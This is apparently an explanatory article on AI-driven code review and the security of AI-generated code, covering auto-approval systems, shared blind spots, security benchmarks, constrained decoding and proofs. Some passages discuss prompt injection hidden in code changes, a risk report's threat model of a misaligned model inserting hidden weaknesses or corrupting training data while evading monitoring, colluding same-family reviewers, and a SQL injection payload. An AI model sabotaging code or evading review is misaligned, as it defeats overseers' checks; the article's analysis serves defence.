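Faster merging may do harm that counts of reverts and incidents don't measure. Developers use review to learn how a system works and why colleagues built it that way. DX cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects, and warns that teams may gradually lose their understanding of their own software. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off favorable for now, because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review, but expect that this could change as RADAR covers more.

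### Zero reverts in 671 changes at Vercel

Other organizations have adopted similar systems. At the language-learning company Duolingo, a bot that assesses risk helped cut merge times from 18 hours to 12, as Deitke reports in *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (2026). PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

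The web-hosting company Vercel has published more detailed results in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Vercel is reporting on its own product, since its agent approves the changes. The trial took place in one large repository that holds the company's website, documentation and customer dashboard. Before the trial, people had approved more than half of the changes without comment.

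Vercel's system is simpler than Meta's. A language model labels each change high-risk or low-risk, and low-risk changes can merge without a human reviewer. Whatever the label, two fixed rules require a person to review any change to 100 or more files and any change to protected parts of the code. The model labelled 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% could skip review unless a fixed rule applied. An attacker could also hide instructions to the model in the text of a change. Vercel therefore removes invisible characters, and it never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors.

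During the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped human review and the team reverted none of them. That does not mean the true revert rate is zero. If each change has a probability p of being reverted, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no reverts in 671 changes is

(1 − p)⁶⁷¹.

If the true revert rate were 0.2%, the chance of seeing no reverts would be 26%, so the result would be unsurprising. At 0.6%, which would produce about four reverts on average, the chance falls to about 2%. Much higher rates are hard to reconcile with the result, which is why Vercel gives 0.6% as its upper limit. That rate would be tolerable in one repository, but across the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged it would mean about 2,000 reverts.

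The same arithmetic applies to Meta's 60-day rule. A runbook that causes an incident in 3% of its changes still has about a 5% chance of making 100 changes without an incident. The rule therefore offers much better protection when a runbook has thousands of merged changes than when it has a hundred.

Vercel compares the 671 changes with 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway, two of which the team reverted. If review made no difference, there would still be about a 19% chance that both reverts fell in the reviewed group, so the comparison provides very little evidence about the effect of review. Authors could also choose to ask for a review, and may have done so when they were less sure of their work.

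Only one rollback in the trial involved an incident. The model had labelled that change high-risk, and a person had approved it. This is a single case, but it shows that human review does not always stop a bad change.

Vercel also reports that reviewers had more time for the changes that needed human review. Their load fell from 13 changes a week to about five, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The extra time may explain part of that rise, but reviewers could now also see the model's warning and the reasons for it, which may have helped them decide where to look.

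## How Anthropic uses Claude to review code written by Claude

The Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding agent, uses Claude models to both write and review code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

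The Claude Code team automated most of its code review because people could not keep up. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks human approvals, human comments and time spent waiting for a person. It also tracks revert and incident rates to check that the time saved on review isn't lost to fixing broken code.

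### From first draft to gradual release

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before submission | Claude runs the tests, build and linter; a second agent reads the edits |
| Required checks | Automatic tests on several platforms; a failure blocks the merge |
| Claude review | Agents search for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding |
| Security review | A separate pass; open findings from either review block the merge |
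| Approval | A classifier asks for no person, one or two |
| Merging | The checks run again on the latest version of the codebase |
| Release | Anthropic staff use the change first, then users get it gradually |
| Recovery | The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and undo them |

The second agent starts with a fresh context, without the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, so it is less likely to adopt the first agent's assumptions.

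In the main review, extra searchers can find more bugs, and voters can remove false alarms. Voters examine only what the searchers report, so they cannot recover a bug that every searcher missed. They may also reject a real bug.

Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, regardless of the classifier's output, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, lists these parts as billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the required checks.

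Agents often make the repairs too. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes how, after a reviewer finds a problem, an agent can fix it before the author returns to the change. This cycle of review and repair can go on too long. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) describes one change that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

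The web shop's login bug would probably pass every stage up to release. Nothing in the code shows that some old accounts have a space in the saved address, so reviewing it again would not help much. The team might catch the bug during a gradual release, if an early user had such an account and somebody noticed the complaint. If the new code were behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release), the team could then turn it off within minutes.

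Flags also make the revert share harder to interpret, because turning off a flag stops the harm without reverting the change. The share can therefore fall as a team puts more of its work behind flags, even if the code is no better. Anthropic also released stronger models during those months, and they may have written better code. A lower share of a larger total can still mean more failures. If merges exactly doubled and the revert share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts rose by 20%. Still, the figures are decent evidence that shifting code review from people to Claude did not cause a large increase in obvious failures.

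### In March, a person still had to approve

People had a smaller role in the October process than in the one Anthropic described in March 2026, when it released a version of the reviewer to customers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the company ran the system on nearly every change, but that approval was "still a human call". By October, the Claude Code team no longer required any approval for the changes its classifier rated safest, though the AI reviewer still could not approve changes itself.

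Anthropic's guidance for customers is more conservative. In *AI in the PR review loop*, the AI reviewer's findings don't approve or block a change, and a code owner (a person responsible for that part of the code) must approve it. The difference may be reasonable, since many customers lack a staff of willing testers and a fast way to undo a release. If so, the Claude Code team's results are weak evidence of what would happen at a company that copied only the AI review.

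The March announcement also included figures for the reviewer. Before Anthropic introduced it, 16% of changes got substantive review comments, and afterward 54% did. The reviewer reported problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. A review took about 20 minutes and usually cost $15 to $25. The reviewer flagged one short change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said they would not have caught the problem.

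Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate may be higher, because a busy engineer can ignore a doubtful comment without marking it. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The ratings that Anthropic collects from customers to tune the reviewer don't measure this either, because customers can only mark existing comments as useful or wrong.

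The Claude Code team has a better way to check for bugs the reviewer misses. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and rejects any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that does not raise the score on these tests. This tests the reviewer on bugs that got through, but only those that caused enough trouble for someone to notice.

### When author and reviewer miss the same faults

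Paddo's main objection is that every reviewer in the process is Claude. If Claude tends to overlook a certain fault when it writes code, it may overlook the same fault when it reviews.

Suppose a codebase has 100 faults and each of two reviewers misses 20 of them. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 20 that got past the first, which leaves 4.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are faults that neither can see. Those 10 faults always get through. Each reviewer also misses 10 of the other 90, or one in nine, and these misses are independent. The expected number that both miss is

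10 + 90 × (1/9) × (1/9) ≈ 11.1.

The pair therefore misses about 11% of the faults, nearly three times as many as independent reviewers would. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spots hardly helps:

| Number of reviewers | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

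A third reviewer that also misses 20% of faults, but independently of the first two, would cut the share of faults missed from 11.1% to 2.2%. On these assumptions, adding one such reviewer catches more faults than adding any number of reviewers similar to the first two. The one-half figure is only an illustration, and the true overlap probably varies with the type of fault.

When the same model writes and reviews code, the reviewer is likely to miss many of the faults the writer missed. The model would usually have fixed any fault it detected while writing, so the faults left for review are mostly ones it tends not to detect. A model that catches 80% of bugs in other people's code might catch fewer in its own.

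Missing information, as with the login bug, causes shared misses too, and a different model does not cure those.

### Evidence on shared blind spots

AI agents can sometimes recognize flaws in code they wrote. When asked, the agents in Sun and colleagues' security tests identified most of the flaws they had just written. They may be unable to recognize the rest, or they may have missed them by chance and would find them on a second attempt.

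Repeated runs can help distinguish errors specific to one model from errors common to all models, and paddo tried some on real changes from a working codebase. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol dropped one instruction in all four of its runs, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. On another change, none of the models passed. These few examples involve writing code, not reviewing it, but they suggest that both kinds of error occur.

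Paddo also has other companies' models review code after Claude has reviewed it. Of 51 such reviews over about five weeks, 45 found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. The serious bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a file path that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of these models' findings were wrong.

The logs are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 serious results, and developers edited some of the code between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs may have been new. Claude also did not review the code a second time for comparison. Any second review might find something the first one missed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using a different model. Claude also ran at medium effort, which is probably a weaker check than Anthropic's parallel searchers.

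Public projects provide far more data, but in less detail. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written changes, of which 248,641 had at least one AI review. In 208,145 cases, most of them from GitHub's Copilot, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. Claude Code reviewed only 10 of the 2,052 AI-reviewed changes it had written, so Anthropic's practice of having Claude review code written by Claude was rare in this sample, which ends in April 2026.

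Three of the four AI products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared left an average of 58% to 65% more comments when reviewing their own changes. They would presumably have left fewer if they simply approved their own work. Most of the gap came from a minority of changes with very many comments, and the changes being compared also differed in size and language. More comments also do not necessarily mean more bugs found. The researchers say they cannot use their data to test for shared failures, because public records don't show which model a product used or which changes had real defects.

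They instead propose a controlled experiment that plants known faults in realistic changes and compares reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an independent one. This would measure the overlap that had to be assumed in the arithmetic above.

MCR-Bench, released in August 2026, covers part of this by testing AI reviewers over several rounds. VirtusLab's *Agent fleet self-reviews* reports that models detected fewer defects in later rounds than in the first. This supports limiting the number of rounds, as the Claude Code team does, and is consistent with the table, where nearly all the benefit comes from the first extra review.

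Models may also judge their own work too kindly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models scored their own summaries of news articles above others that people considered equally good. The result may not carry over to finding crashes or security holes, because the models were older and scoring a summary is different from searching code for a bug. It is more worrying for questions of taste that no test can settle, such as whether a change is needlessly complicated.

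*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations use coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer and so benefits if that number looks alarming. 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, which catches false alarms but not the faults the reviewer missed.

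### AI critics as help for human judges

AI reviewers were preceded by research on critics, models that point out faults in an answer to help a person judge it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early critic for code, OpenAI's CriticGPT. To get examples with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as a reviewer would. They then trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write critiques that human raters would score highly.

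Raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code. The model also caught more bugs than the human reviewers, but it reported some that did not exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, so their main contribution was to discard bad findings.

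On the Claude Code team, voting agents now do much of that work. If they do it well, a person adds little by rechecking their findings and would be more useful asking whether the change should exist or what it might break elsewhere. CriticGPT's results give limited support for giving AI reviewers more of the work, because the researchers trained it on short answers with faults that a reviewer could point to in one place, whereas a fault in an agent's change may be spread over several files.

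Later critics needed less human labor to train. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when its comments led another model to produce a program that passed the tests. In the best case, this more than doubled the rate of correct programs. The critic also helped a stronger model than the one it had trained with, so a weaker reviewer can be useful to a stronger author. But the method teaches a critic to find only the faults that tests can detect, and review matters most for the faults that tests miss.

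*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes OpenAI's reviewer for its Codex coding agent. OpenAI gave the reviewer access to the whole repository and let it run code. The company chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers start to ignore a tool that is often wrong. That tradeoff is sensible when a person will also look at the change. If nobody will, the reviewer should report more possible bugs, because a missed bug does more harm and a false alarm wastes only some computing time.

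### Review inside an AI laboratory

At most companies, faulty code changes harm the company's own products and customers. At an AI laboratory, generated code also helps to build the next model, which may then write and review later code. If a fault in the training software caused a model to train on bad data, reverting the code would not repair that model, just as reverting the web shop's code would not restore the addresses in its database.

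Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats reviews of proposed changes as one of its "blocking interventions", controls meant to stop harm before it happens. The report considers the threat that a misaligned model with access to the company's systems might tamper with them in ways that make later catastrophes more likely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists the report's eight pathways to such harm. Two of them involve later models: hidden weaknesses in code that would help a future misaligned model, and corrupted training data.

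Anthropic argues that such harm is unlikely partly because a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, monitoring would probably detect at least one, and the company would then step in. This argument is strong if each attempt has an independent chance of being detected. If a check misses 20% of attempts at random, the chance that it misses five in a row is 0.03%. But if there is a 10% chance that the check cannot recognize this type of attempt at all, the chance that it misses every attempt is at least 10%, however many there are. The same problem arises when Claude reviews code written by Claude. Deliberate harm makes it worse, because a reviewer from the same model family might share the author's aims as well as overlook the same errors.

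Besides code review, the report covers Anthropic's use of sandboxes, its protection of the model's files and its monitoring of how staff use the models. Despite these safeguards, the company raised its own rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there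 were one. After seeing examples that the company withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The review shows that outside experts with access to unpublished evidence were unwilling to base their conclusion on Anthropic's safeguards. They assessed those safeguards as a whole, so the review does not show that the Claude Code team's process is unsafe.

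A conclusion that depends on models having limited capabilities must also be rechecked often. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

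## Experiments on security flaws in generated code

Security flaws are easy for reviewers to miss because an insecure program usually works normally until somebody attacks it. Soon after GitHub released Copilot, researchers began measuring how often code generators introduce such flaws. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 incomplete programs and had Copilot suggest up to 25 ways to finish each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

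Most of the incomplete programs were based on flaws from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, published by the US nonprofit MITRE. Pearce and colleagues chose situations where a simple working answer could contain the flaw, so the 40% rate applies to risky tasks, and everyday code probably has fewer flaws. They looked for only one type of flaw in each program and did not check whether the program worked, so a program they counted as safe could have a different flaw or do nothing useful.

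### A query that an attacker can rewrite

SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. A program is vulnerable to SQL injection when it pastes a user's input straight into such a command. Copilot made this mistake in 33 of 57 programs across the first three scenarios that tested for it.

Suppose the web shop looks up a customer's orders with this Python code:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
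db.execute(query)
```

If the customer types ana@example.com, the database returns Ana's orders. But an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark ends the address early, and the rest becomes part of the command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's orders. The repair is to send the command and the address separately:

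```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the address, and the database treats any value put there as plain text, even if it looks like SQL. A test that looks up Ana's orders passes with either version.

### Programmers who used an assistant

Copilot's insecure suggestions do harm only if a programmer keeps them. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, five short tasks that involved security. 33 of them could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and everyone could search the web. On a database task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without it.

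The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, but its members were, on average, more confident in the security of their code on every task. Within that group, people who wrote secure solutions trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure ones.

The control group was small, and after the researchers adjusted for experience and security training, the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. The fifth task, in C, showed no large difference in security. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes a similar result from Sandoval and colleagues, who studied only C and found just 10% more security bugs with an assistant than without one. The same paper cites a 2023 replication study in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. The early evidence suggests that assistants add some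 security risk, but how much depended on the task and the language.

### Tests that score function and security separately

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) points out that a program passes every security test if it does nothing. Newer benchmarks therefore also run functional tests and count a solution as successful only if it passes both kinds of test.

*BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) tested how well models write the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 frameworks, which are toolkits for building such software. After the functional tests, the researchers launched real attacks on the running programs. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by October 2026, the leading closed models wrote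 programs that were both correct and secure for 56% to 59% of the tasks.

Agents that work in large existing projects score lower. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features of real Python projects. A person had written each feature with a security flaw that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and had an agent write it again from a description that gave no hint of the flaw. The functional tests came from the original project, and the security tests came with the fix. The agent that did best on the functional tests, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks but working and secure code for only 11.8%.

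Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, runs an extended version with 200 tasks. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports these results from September 2026:

| Model | Agent | Working | Secure share of working code | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 42.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 82.1% | 41.5% | 34.1% |
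| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 43.9% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 67.6% | 29.7% | 20.1% |
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 60.3% | 32.4% | 19.6% |

*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), another Endor Labs post from the same day, gives 36.9% for Fable 5.1, a difference of one task. Fable 5.1 ranks first in this comparison with either figure, but more than half of its working solutions are still open to attack.

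Every task in SusVibes is one where a human programmer made a security mistake, so the original human versions would score zero on security. These percentages are therefore not estimates for ordinary programming, and they cannot show that agents are less careful than people.

The scores could also be too low or too high. They may be too low because a security test that came with a particular fix can reject a different but equally safe solution. Zhao and colleagues therefore had people check the tests and revise the ones that were too narrow, and Endor Labs leaves the strictest tasks out of its scores. Scores may be too high if an agent remembers the published fix or finds it in the project's history. Compagna reports that Endor Labs removed credit for such copying in 17 cases for Fable 5.1 and 38 for Opus 5, but none for GPT-6 Astra. A language model made the final decision in each suspicious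 case, so some errors are likely.

Even passing every BaxBench test is weak evidence that a program is secure. *AppSec Core* (2026) notes that the benchmark runs only one to four security tests per application and covers 13 types of weakness.

### Whether better models write safer code

*Beyond Passing Tests* compared thirteen models and found that those with higher scores on difficult programming problems had far fewer security issues per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.97), which suggests that general skill helps. But the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, which sells security tools, found an average security pass rate of 56%, barely above the earlier 55%. The average covers more than 100 models from four years, so progress by a few recent ones would hardly change it. Still, six of the 11 new models Veracode tested scored only 50% to 53%. The best, GPT-5.5, scored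 68%.

Other results show that models have improved much faster at writing working code than at writing secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of four models on 200 tasks, funded by the security company Checkmarx. The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but they produced working code without the flaw under test for only 24% to 36%.

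Two models can also produce working code equally often but differ in how often that code is secure. On the Endor Labs leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each produced working code for 84.9% of the tasks when run in the coding tool Cursor. Opus 4.6 produced code that was both working and secure for 11.2% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so for 24.0%.

The newest models in the September table improved on both measures. GPT-6 Astra gained about 14 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on each. Yet the top three combinations all have a secure share between 41% and 44%. Haynes takes the similar shares of the two newest models as a sign that the problem itself is hard. The benchmark may also contribute to the similarity, because all the models face the same hidden tests, some of which may still be too strict.

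### Why working code can be insecure

Functional tests cover inputs the developers thought of, but security depends on how the program handles inputs an attacker chooses, and sometimes on details that are not visible in the result.

One SusVibes task involved the password check in Django, a web framework. For accounts with no usable password, the safe version of the code takes about as long as a real check before refusing the login. The agent's version refused immediately. Both versions give the correct answer, but the agent's version lets an attacker learn which usernames exist by measuring response times. Attackers can use those usernames in targeted scams or to try stolen passwords.

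Haynes gives an example from the compiler for Vyper, a programming language. The safe code copies an array's contents and then records its length. If a programmer swaps those two lines, every functional test still passes, but an attacker may be able to write data outside the array. Fable 5.1 got the order right.

Projects often lack a test for a flaw until somebody discovers the flaw. The hidden tests in SusVibes exist only because people had already found and fixed each vulnerability. A team that adds a new feature has no such tests to run, so it has to find any flaws some other way.

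Reviewing generated code for security flaws is expensive. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure, and a reviewer would have to examine all 156 to find out which ones. Haynes estimates that this would cost $7,800, assuming half an hour per solution at $100 an hour, compared with $672 for running the model. The half hour is a guess, and the estimate also assumes that reviewers would recognize the flaws. The cost of review is one reason to steer the generator toward secure code in the first place.

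### Security instructions

The simplest method is to mention security in the prompt. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, one general sentence about security helped GPT-5.6 Sol considerably. SusVibes is harder, and its ordinary prompt already includes a general reminder, so Zhao and colleagues tried more specific help with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
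|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first lists likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the actual type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

When the agent listed weaknesses first, it produced five more secure solutions across the 186 tasks but 13 fewer working ones. It named about seven types of weakness per task and still missed at least a third of the relevant ones. Telling the agent the right type led to six more secure solutions and three fewer working ones, but a developer who already knew which flaw to expect would need less help.

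The choice of security advice given to a model affects how safe its code is. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that has a model analyze the risks of a task before writing code. In one test with Python, the method produced safe code in 90.8% of cases, compared with 40.1% when the advice concerned randomly chosen weaknesses. It also improved security on BaxBench, but modestly reduced how often the code worked correctly.

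*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tried two kinds of instruction on BaxBench's 28 applications. One was a reminder that matched the benchmark's own security tests, and the other was a set of security requirements drawn from a database. Each cell shows how many of the working programs were secure.

| Setup | No reminder | Matching reminder | Requirements from database |
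|---|---|---|---|
| Single request to the model | 17 of 26 | 18 of 21 | 23 of 27 |
| Agent, FastAPI framework | 16 of 23 | 15 of 18 | 20 of 22 |
| Agent, Flask framework | 18 of 24 | 16 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

Both kinds of instruction raised the secure share in every row. In the Flask row, however, the database requirements raised it from 75% to 83% because fewer programs worked, and the number that were both working and secure fell from 18 to 15. With only 28 applications in each run, differences of two or three programs could also be due to chance.

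Some of the apparent loss of function may come from the tests. *AppSec Core* examined 23 tasks, taken from another benchmark, in which the code had become secure. In seven of them, a functional test failed because the code enforced a security requirement that the test did not allow for. For example, code that limits login attempts would fail a test that logs in fifty times in a row.

A team can also choose tools with safe defaults. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web application in two codebases and ran 33 attack tests on the results. The differences in score came mostly from the framework.

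### Training and static-analysis feedback

Training on secure examples removes the need for a special prompt. If the examples consistently use a placeholder for user input in database queries, the model learns to assign a higher probability to the placeholder than to the quotation mark and plus sign that would paste the input into the query. The example code must also work, or the model may learn to leave out useful features.

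*SecPI* (2026) applies such training to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their answer. The researchers noticed that these models did badly on BaxBench, perhaps because of its unusual format. Before the security training, they combined 484 server descriptions with 14 frameworks to make 6,776 practice tasks, and trained the models on solutions that passed functional tests. They used the resulting models as the baseline, so that gains from learning the format would not be counted as gains in security.

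More general training can improve the function of a model's code much more than its security. Zhao and colleagues found that, in the agent framework OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working code for 19.9% of the SusVibes tasks and Gemini 3 Pro for 50.5%. The share of tasks with code that was both working and secure rose only from 8.1% to 10.8%. If developers reward a model mainly for passing functional tests, training does little to discourage flaws that those tests miss.

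After a model drafts code, a static analysis tool can scan it, and the harness can add the tool's warnings to the prompt so that the model writes a new version. This works best for flaws with a recognizable pattern, such as user input that flows into a database command. Pearce and colleagues used GitHub's CodeQL to detect most flaws, but they had to judge 14 of their 54 main scenarios by hand, including every scenario about missing login checks or dangerous file uploads. An agent that relied on the same scans would have received no warning about those flaws.

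Feedback also doesn't always lead to a successful repair. At Google, specific advice about inefficient code reduced static-analysis warnings by only about a tenth. If a developer uses the same tool to give feedback and to measure progress, fewer warnings may mean only that the model now avoids the patterns the tool recognizes. Attacking the running program, as BaxBench does, is a better check.

### Blocking invalid tokens

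As a model writes a program, constrained decoding blocks any next token that would make it impossible to finish the program without breaking a formal rule.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) does this with types in the programming language TypeScript. A type states what kind of value something is, such as a number or a piece of text. The compiler, which checks and translates the code, reports an error when a program uses the wrong type. Suppose a model has written the start of this line, where `price` is a number:

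```typescript
const digits: number = price.
```

The finished line has to produce a number. For simplicity, suppose the model considers only three continuations and each is a single token.

| Continuation | Original probability | Can the line still produce a number? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `toUpperCase` | 0.5 | No, because numbers have no such operation | 0 |
| `toString` | 0.3 | Yes, with `toString().length` | 0.6 |
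| `toFixed` | 0.2 | Yes, with `toFixed(2).length` | 0.4 |

The software then goes through these steps:

1. It adds a candidate token to the code so far and passes the result to a checker.
2. The checker works out whether any further text could complete the code with the right types.
3. If no such text exists, the software sets the token's probability to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. For `toString`, this gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6.
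5. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the code and starts again with the next token.

The checker has to look ahead. `toString` turns the price into text, which is the wrong type for this line, but the text's length is a number. A checker that tested only the immediate result would wrongly block `toString`.

The rule has a short mathematical form. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) treats a programming language as the set L of all texts that are valid programs. If p is the code so far and t is a candidate token, the software allows t only when

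there is some text s such that p + t + s is in L.

The TypeScript work uses a checker called a prefix automaton to answer this question. The checker reads the code one character at a time, because a token may contain only part of a name, and tracks the ways the code could still become valid.

Their method more than halved compilation errors when a diverse set of models wrote, translated and repaired code. It also consistently increased the share of programs that worked, whereas security instructions often reduced it. The benefit is probably smaller for a modern agent that can run the compiler and correct its own type errors. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities during generation, which users of commercial models often lack.

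Constrained decoding is well suited to rules about syntax, types, available operations and the number of inputs a function takes. It can also enforce some security rules, if programmers can express them as types. The web shop could make its database function accept only a special query type, and let code build such queries only from fixed text with placeholders. Pasting a customer's address into the command would then be a type error, and the software could block it before the model finished the line.

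Many other flaws occur in code whose types are valid. The fast and slow versions of Django's password check both return a yes or no, and swapping the two lines in Vyper's compiler leaves every type unchanged. A checker for such flaws would have to predict how the program behaves on every input. No algorithm can do this correctly for all programs, so a practical checker must either reject some safe programs or let some unsafe ones through. A mathematical proof can sometimes show whether a particular program is safe, provided somebody has defined "safe" exactly.

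## Claude, Theorem and proofs about 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, published proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The proofs, which Claude wrote, show that certain programs built from these libraries cannot crash on any input up to a fixed size. No feasible amount of testing could establish this.

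### A specification, a proof and a checker

Formal verification starts with a specification and a proof that the program meets it. A separate program, the checker, then goes through the proof step by step. Take a program that puts two numbers in order:

```
if a ≤ b: return [a, b]
otherwise: return [b, a]
```

The specification requires the output to contain the same two numbers, with neither one followed by a smaller one. The proof has two cases:

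1. If a ≤ b, the program returns [a, b]. These are the same two numbers, and they are in order because a ≤ b.
2. If a ≤ b is false, then b < a. The program returns [b, a]. These are the same two numbers, and they are in order because b < a.

One of the two cases always applies, so the program is correct for all of the infinitely many pairs of numbers. For longer lists, a proof can show that if a program sorts every list of n items correctly, it also sorts every list of n + 1 items correctly. Together with the trivial case of one item, that covers every length.

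Rocq and Lean are proof assistants, tools for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker at the core of each tool accepts a step, no matter who wrote it, only if it follows from earlier steps by a fixed set of logical rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model writing proofs can therefore hallucinate without doing harm. The checker rejects the invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

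George Necula showed in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) how a proof can replace trust in a program's author. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may read only certain parts of memory. The author sends the code together with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer checks the proof and runs the code only if the proof is valid. Checking the proof is fairly easy, even though finding it may be hard. If somebody tampers with the code on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered code still obeys the policy.

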